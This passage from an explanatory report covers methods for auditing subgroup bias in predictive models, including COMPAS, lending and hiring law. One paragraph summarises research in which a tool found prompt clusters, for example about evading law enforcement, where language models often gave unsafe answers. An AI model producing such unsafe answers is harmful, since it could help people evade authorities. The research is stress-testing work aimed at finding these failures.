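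A proof that a slice is the worst in the data doesn't show that it is the worst in the population. The 2025 paper includes a theorem that limits how much larger the true maximum could be. With 95% confidence, it exceeds the observed one by at most

4 × √((2d + log 80) / (2N))

where d is the number of yes-or-no attributes and N is the size of the smaller set of people. For 20 attributes and 10,000 people, this margin is 0.19, larger than the discrepancy in the toolkit's example. A margin of 0.02 would require about 890,000 people in each set. The census estimates settled down with far fewer records than that, but the theorem itself offers little reassurance in an audit of ordinary size.

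The theorem also does not give a p-value. An auditor could get one by shuffling the decisions and repeating the search, but 999 searches of ten minutes each would take about a week on one machine.

### Exploring subgroups with Divisi

In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) treat subgroup search as a way to explore data, not as a test. By default, their tool draws 100 records at random and considers only subgroup descriptions that match at least one of them. A subgroup with 1% of the records has a 63% chance of being represented in the sample, and a subgroup with 5% has a 99% chance. Users can draw more records or draw them only from the model's errors. The search starts with the best single attribute values and adds others, up to three attributes in all.

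This shortcut makes it practical to search very wide tables. On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to about 100 times faster than a Slice Finder-style search, and a method based on DivExplorer needed too much memory to run. On two datasets with 12 and 22 features, Divisi and the Slice Finder-style search took about the same time.

Sivaraman and colleagues used Divisi to look for prompts that lead language models to give unsafe answers. Their dataset had about 38,000 prompts and 145,000 answers, with two answers in each row. They grouped the words in the prompts into 5,000 clusters and used the presence of each cluster as an attribute. The search took about six seconds.

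One subgroup consisted of prompts containing words from both a "law" cluster and an "enforcement" cluster, and many of these prompts were about evading the authorities. Both answers were unsafe for 84% of the prompts in this subgroup. The rate was 80% for the enforcement words alone and 52% for the law words alone, so the enforcement words accounted for most of the pattern. Another search looked for prompts that produced one safe answer and one unsafe one. This happened for 29% of prompts asking for addresses, compared with 15.9% overall, and for more than 38% of those that also contained "try" or "trying".

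Divisi searches one part of the data and displays rates from another, which avoids much of the exaggeration introduced by searching. But users also re-rank subgroups by the displayed rates, which reintroduces some of that exaggeration. In the prompt dataset, each prompt appears in about two rows on average, so the two parts are not fully independent unless the split keeps each prompt's rows together.

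In a study of Divisi with 13 data scientists, several found patterns they had not expected, such as how rarely flight delays appeared among the leading subgroups of dissatisfied airline passengers. Five wondered whether a pattern might be due to chance or to correlated attributes, which Divisi cannot test. Divisi's findings are therefore best used as hypotheses to check on new data.

### What the comparisons show

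The direct evidence in favour of scans comes mainly from the people who developed them. Zhang and Neill compared Bias Scan with a lasso regression on the residuals in synthetic tests, setting both methods to a 5% false positive rate. The lasso could choose among all combinations of two, three or four attribute values, up to 2,376 terms. It detected the bias more often than the scan when all 100 affected people shared one combination of two or three values. When Zhang and Neill spread the bias over several related combinations, the lasso detected it about 25% of the time, compared with 60% for the scan.

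The scan also located the spread-out bias better. When the bias covered eight combinations of three values, the scan found 75% of the affected people on average, and 80% of those it flagged were affected. The lasso found 35% of the affected people, and 45% of those it flagged were affected. However, the eight combinations together formed the kind of subgroup that a scan searches for, with a set of allowed values on each attribute. A different method might have done better if the bias had grown steadily with age or affected unrelated combinations.

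Boxer and colleagues used their 100 partly simulated COMPAS datasets to compare Conditional Bias Scan with GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. They planted a bias in part of a protected class and measured the overlap between the affected people and the flagged ones. All four types of scan had higher overlap than either of the other methods. When the bias affected the whole class, Multiaccuracy Boost did nearly as well as the scans, and so did GerryFair if the bias consisted of inflated predictions.

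Boxer and colleagues had to adapt both comparison methods, which were built to correct models, and they acknowledge that neither was necessarily meant to locate bias precisely. They added an option to GerryFair to search for bias in one direction, ran it for both false positives and false negatives, and reported the version that usually did better. They also removed people outside the protected class from its results before measuring overlap. These choices seem fair to GerryFair, although the scan still had the advantage of being given the class to search.

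The test of Multiaccuracy Boost is much less informative. The adapted version could return only the whole protected class, its members with predictions above 0.5, or its members with predictions of 0.5 or below. The planted subgroup typically covered about a quarter of the class, so returning the whole class would give an overlap of about 0.25 even if the algorithm had corrected the right people. A better test would have used the people whose predictions the algorithm changed most.

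Other researchers have mostly compared the alternatives to scanning with each other. In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues used integer programming to find groups that were more unfair, by GerryFair's own measure, than those GerryFair found. This suggests that GerryFair's regression can miss the worst group, but the experiment did not include a scan. The toolkit paper *humancompatible.detect* criticises the scan in AI Fairness 360 for using a non-standard definition of bias and for not guaranteeing the best answer. Both points are reasonable, but the paper reports no test of how often the scan fails to find the best answer.

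An independent analysis of COMPAS provides a partial check on Zhang and Neill's findings. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted one model to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants and another to whether they reoffended, then compared how much each attribute contributed to the two models. Like Zhang and Neill, they found that COMPAS underestimated risk for some young defendants, in their case those aged 18 and 19, and overestimated it for women.

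The two analyses disagree about race and prior offences. Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier than their outcomes warranted but treated prior offences about correctly. Zhang and Neill found a strong bias by prior offences and none by race. The disagreement probably comes more from what each analysis compared than from how it searched. Tan and colleagues compared each attribute's separate contribution to the score and to the outcome, while Zhang and Neill tested calibration.

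### Matching the method to the audit

A scan is most useful when the table has a moderate number of categorical attributes, the bias may cover several values of each, and the auditor needs a p-value that accounts for the whole search. FairTree is a better choice if the exact age at which a problem starts matters. Integer programming is better when someone needs proof that no slice in the data has a larger disparity.

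Using more than one method is reasonable, but two methods that flag the same people in the same records do not confirm each other, because both can pick up the same chance excess. It is safer to choose one method in advance for the main test, or to test every subgroup the methods flag on held-out data.

| Method | Groups it searches | Guarantee of finding the worst group | Control of false alarms | Readability |
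|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Scan | Any set of values on each attribute | Only for one attribute at a time | Randomisation test of the whole search | Good with a complexity penalty |
| Lasso on residuals | Combinations of single values | None; it finds the best overall fit | Penalty, which simulation can calibrate | Fair; one bias may span many terms |
| FairTree | Successive splits, including on continuous attributes | None | Test at each split | Good |
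| GerryFair | People above a cut-off on a weighted sum | None with its regression heuristic | Large-sample bounds, no p-value | Poor |
| Multiaccuracy Boost | Patterns that a regression or tree can fit | None | New data for each round, if available | Poor; it returns corrected predictions |
| SliceLine and DivExplorer | One value for each named attribute | Yes, within limits on size and length | Minimum size; tests depend on the tool | Good |
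| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | One value for each named attribute | Yes, if the solver finishes | Large-sample bound, no p-value | Good |
| Divisi | One value for each of up to three attributes by default | None; it samples records | Separate evaluation data, no test | Good, with interactive editing |

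## What a flagged subgroup does and does not show

A significant scan result identifies a subgroup whose observed rate differs from the expected rate, but it does not explain the difference. Epidemiologists have spent decades investigating similar geographic clusters of disease and have seldom found the causes. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed 428 investigations by US health agencies between 1990 and 2011 into suspected excesses of cancer in particular communities. Agencies confirmed an excess in 72 of the 567 cancer categories investigated (13%), linked three to a suspected exposure, and established a clear cause for one.

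That one was a cluster of cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers. The other two links concerned childhood leukaemia in Woburn, Massachusetts, and Toms River, New Jersey. Goodman and colleagues note that one association appeared only in boys and the other only in girls, and that studies elsewhere have not confirmed either one.

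These figures don't give a false alarm rate for scans, because worried residents chose the places to investigate. But they still matter for audits, because only three of the 72 confirmed statistical excesses were linked to a possible cause.

Many suspected disease clusters had no real excess of cases, because people noticed the cases first and drew the boundary around them afterwards. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a wall and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Suppose a town has ten neighbourhoods, each with one expected case of a cancer. The chance that any one neighbourhood will have four or more cases is 1.9%, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is 17%. If investigators look only at a neighbourhood with four cases, its rate looks four times too high, even if the town as a whole has exactly the ten cases expected.

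An analysis of Minnesota counties found 100,000 "clusters" across 85 types of cancer. Of these, 1,500 were statistically significant, a number that chance alone could produce. A scan's randomisation test corrects for searching many subgroups, but the correction is no longer valid if the auditor then trims the flagged subgroup by hand to make the gap larger.

Auditors have a large advantage over epidemiologists because they can often refit a model and see whether the gap closes. The exposure that caused a cancer may have happened decades ago, with no record of who was exposed. Auditors should do much better than three in 72 when the cause is in the model, but they may do no better when it lies in how police or lenders produced the records.

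### Explanations the auditor has to separate

Mulang' and colleagues call the output of a subset scan "merely descriptive". Even when chance is an unlikely explanation for a flagged subgroup, several other explanations remain, and each needs a different check.

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misfitted model | A regression counts three overlapping warnings about late payment as separate | Fit a more flexible model to the same inputs |
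| Missing predictor | A lender does not ask about savings | Add the predictor and refit |
| Wrongly measured outcome | Police catch more of the offences in some groups than in others | Scan again with another measure of the outcome |
| Difference in base rates | A group with a higher true risk has more false positives | Scan the predicted probabilities for miscalibration |
| Change in the population | A large employer closes after the model's training | Compare the gap before and after the change |

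Zhang and Neill designed Bias Scan mainly for misfitted models, where a method that does well overall is too inflexible to predict well for some subgroup. A missing predictor can also cause errors for a subgroup. Suppose 10% of borrowers with savings default, compared with 30% of those without. If three-quarters of women but a quarter of men have savings, then 15% of women and 25% of men default. A model that uses neither sex nor savings predicts 20% for everyone, so a scan by sex finds that the model overestimates women's risk. Adding savings to the model corrects this without using sex.

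Missing predictors also affect the pattern of clusters on a map. Goodman and colleagues describe a study of prostate cancer in Maryland that first found four significant clusters of high or low rates. The pattern changed after the researchers adjusted for age, race and year of diagnosis, and again when they added social and economic conditions.

A change in the population can be seen by comparing outcomes over time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 shop workers a default probability of 20% and 250 of them default. If the rate was 20% among the 500 who borrowed in the first half of the year and 30% among the rest, the model was right until something changed. A misfitted model would more likely have been wrong from the start. The equivalent mistake in cancer investigations is to use an old population count. A town that has grown by 50% will have about 50% more cases, even if no one's risk has changed.

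Differences in base rates matter mostly for scans of error rates. They could explain part of the age gap in COMPAS's false positives, because Boxer and colleagues report that 56% of defendants under 25 reoffended, compared with 46% of older defendants. But this explanation holds only if the recorded rates are accurate.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The COMPAS data record new arrests, not new offences, and this can affect a scan's results. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 reoffend. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 50% of those in group B, so the recorded rates are 24% and 15%. The table gives group B's score for two models, each calculated in the direction in which that model is wrong.

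| Model | Predictions for A and B | Score against arrests | Score against actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on arrests | 24% and 15% | 0 | 72 |
| Correct about reoffending | 30% and 30% | 61 | 0 |

The model trained on arrests passes the audit even though it predicts much higher risk for group A than for group B, and the two groups behave identically. The accurate model fails because it appears to overestimate group B's risk. Held-out data would not help, because the same police made the arrests recorded there.

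The auditor rarely knows how many offences go unrecorded, but can calculate how uneven the recording would have to be to explain a finding. Zhang and Neill's refitted model predicted that 50% of men under 25 would reoffend, and 60% were rearrested. If police caught reoffenders in this group 20% more often than other reoffenders with the same predictions, that alone would produce the gap. A difference that size is plausible, so the finding is good evidence that the model underestimated young men's arrests but much weaker evidence that it underestimated their offending.

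### Subgroups with odd definitions

Zhang and Neill's other finding from the refitted model was a subgroup of women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Adjusting predictions for only this subgroup would be hard to defend. Suppose the model predicts risks of 45% and 50% for two women charged with misdemeanours, whose COMPAS scores are 5 and 6. Multiplying the flagged women's odds by 0.43, the ratio that best fits the data, would lower the second woman's predicted risk to 30% and leave the first woman's at 45%. Nobody could explain to the first woman why her predicted risk was now higher than that of a woman with a higher COMPAS score.

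It is better to treat an oddly defined subgroup as a hint, write down a simpler version, such as all women charged with misdemeanours, and test that on new records. An odd definition can still have a sensible cause. For example, a subgroup may combine two districts on opposite sides of a city because one of the lender's offices handles both. The auditor should ask someone who knows the lender before discarding the finding, but an explanation invented after seeing the subgroup is not evidence for the finding.

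Very small subgroups need similar caution, even when they score highly. In one of Boxer and colleagues' COMPAS scans, seven Native American men aged 25 and over, one of whom reoffended, scored 31.2, while 246 women under 25 scored 18.7. Seven people can score that highly only if the estimated probability of reoffending was close to 1 for at least some of them. The comparison group was two women, both of whom reoffended. The score therefore probably reflects a poor estimate of the expected rate, and an auditor should check the size of the comparison group before interpreting the score.

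### Correcting the model or changing the policy

The obvious remedy is to correct the predictions for the flagged subgroup, either by multiplying the predicted odds by a constant or by adding a term for the subgroup and refitting the model. There is some evidence that this works. In synthetic tests, Zhang and Neill added the scan's subgroup to a logistic regression, and the resulting model predicted new data better than a lasso on combinations of attribute values.

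Boxer and colleagues object to treating correction as the main remedy. They argue that building auditing tools into correction methods encourages people to see the model as what needs fixing, when the bias may come from the data or from wider social problems. People affected by a model may also disagree about what would be fair, so there may be no single best correction. Boxer and colleagues also favour considering larger policy changes.

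Their argument is strongest when the recorded outcome is wrong. In the example with two groups, "correcting" the accurate model would lower group B's predictions to 15% and group A's to 24%, which builds the difference in policing into the model. The same problem arises with the men under 25. Correcting their predictions means multiplying their odds by about 1.5, so a man's predicted risk of 45% would rise to 55%, and a court that used a 50% threshold would start to treat him as high-risk. The correction would also add to the false positives among young defendants, who already had more than older defendants.

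But a change in policy may take years, and Boxer and colleagues do not test one. The remedy should depend on why the subgroup was flagged. If a lender's regression overestimates the risk of people with several late payments because it double-counts the warnings, the lender should fix the regression. Where base rates differ and the predictions are accurate, a court could instead change how it treats people with high scores, for example by helping them get to hearings.

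### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. As Jafta and colleagues summarise it, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and the employer has given the required notices. The city's 2023 implementing rules require an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of Black women and 50% of white men, the most-selected group, the ratio for Black women is 0.6.

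The rules require these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An audit would catch the bias in the toy example, where a model favours only Black men and white women, but it would miss a bias against women over 50 because age is not a required category. A scan could find that bias, but it would not satisfy the law by itself because it does not produce the required ratios. A scan by the employer's own staff would also not be independent.

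The EU AI Act is less specific about numbers. It classes certain systems as high-risk, including some used for credit scoring, and requires their providers to identify, prevent and reduce possible biases through how they manage data. A scan of predictions on test data would be useful evidence of this work but could not replace an examination of the training data.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The listed areas include employment and education, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on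 AI*. A provider that follows the official technical standards can presume that it meets the matching requirements, but by October the only standard ready for high-risk systems was on quality management, so providers have no official standard for bias testing.

The amended Act also affects which attributes a provider can scan. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only as far as strictly necessary and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A subset scan searches for groups that nobody has named in advance, so a provider that wants to scan every sensitive attribute at once will probably find it harder to show necessity than one with a specific concern about ethnic origin.

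### What an audit report should state

Jafta and colleagues observe that laws like these require an audit but say little about how to judge its evidence. They list what a regulator should ask for in an audit of decisions by place, and suggest that auditors record their choices in a time-stamped plan before seeing the outcomes, much as researchers register a clinical trial. For a subset scan, the report should state:

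- the fairness question, the expected rate, and why that rate is the right comparison;
- whom the records cover, how they measure the outcome, and what that measure is likely to miss;
- the attributes, age bands, complexity penalty and number of restarts, with the date on which the auditor fixed them;
- every scan the auditor ran, including those that found nothing, with the null hypothesis and the number of simulated datasets for each;
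- the flagged subgroup in plain words, with its size, expected and observed rates and p-value, and the size of any comparison group;
- the gap in held-out data, with a confidence interval;
- other subgroups that scored nearly as high;
- the explanations the auditor checked, and those that remain possible;
- any proposed remedy, and whose predictions or treatment it would change;
- the smallest bias the scan would probably have detected;
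- the scope of the conclusion, since a significant result is evidence of a departure from the stated expected rate and not proof of what caused it.
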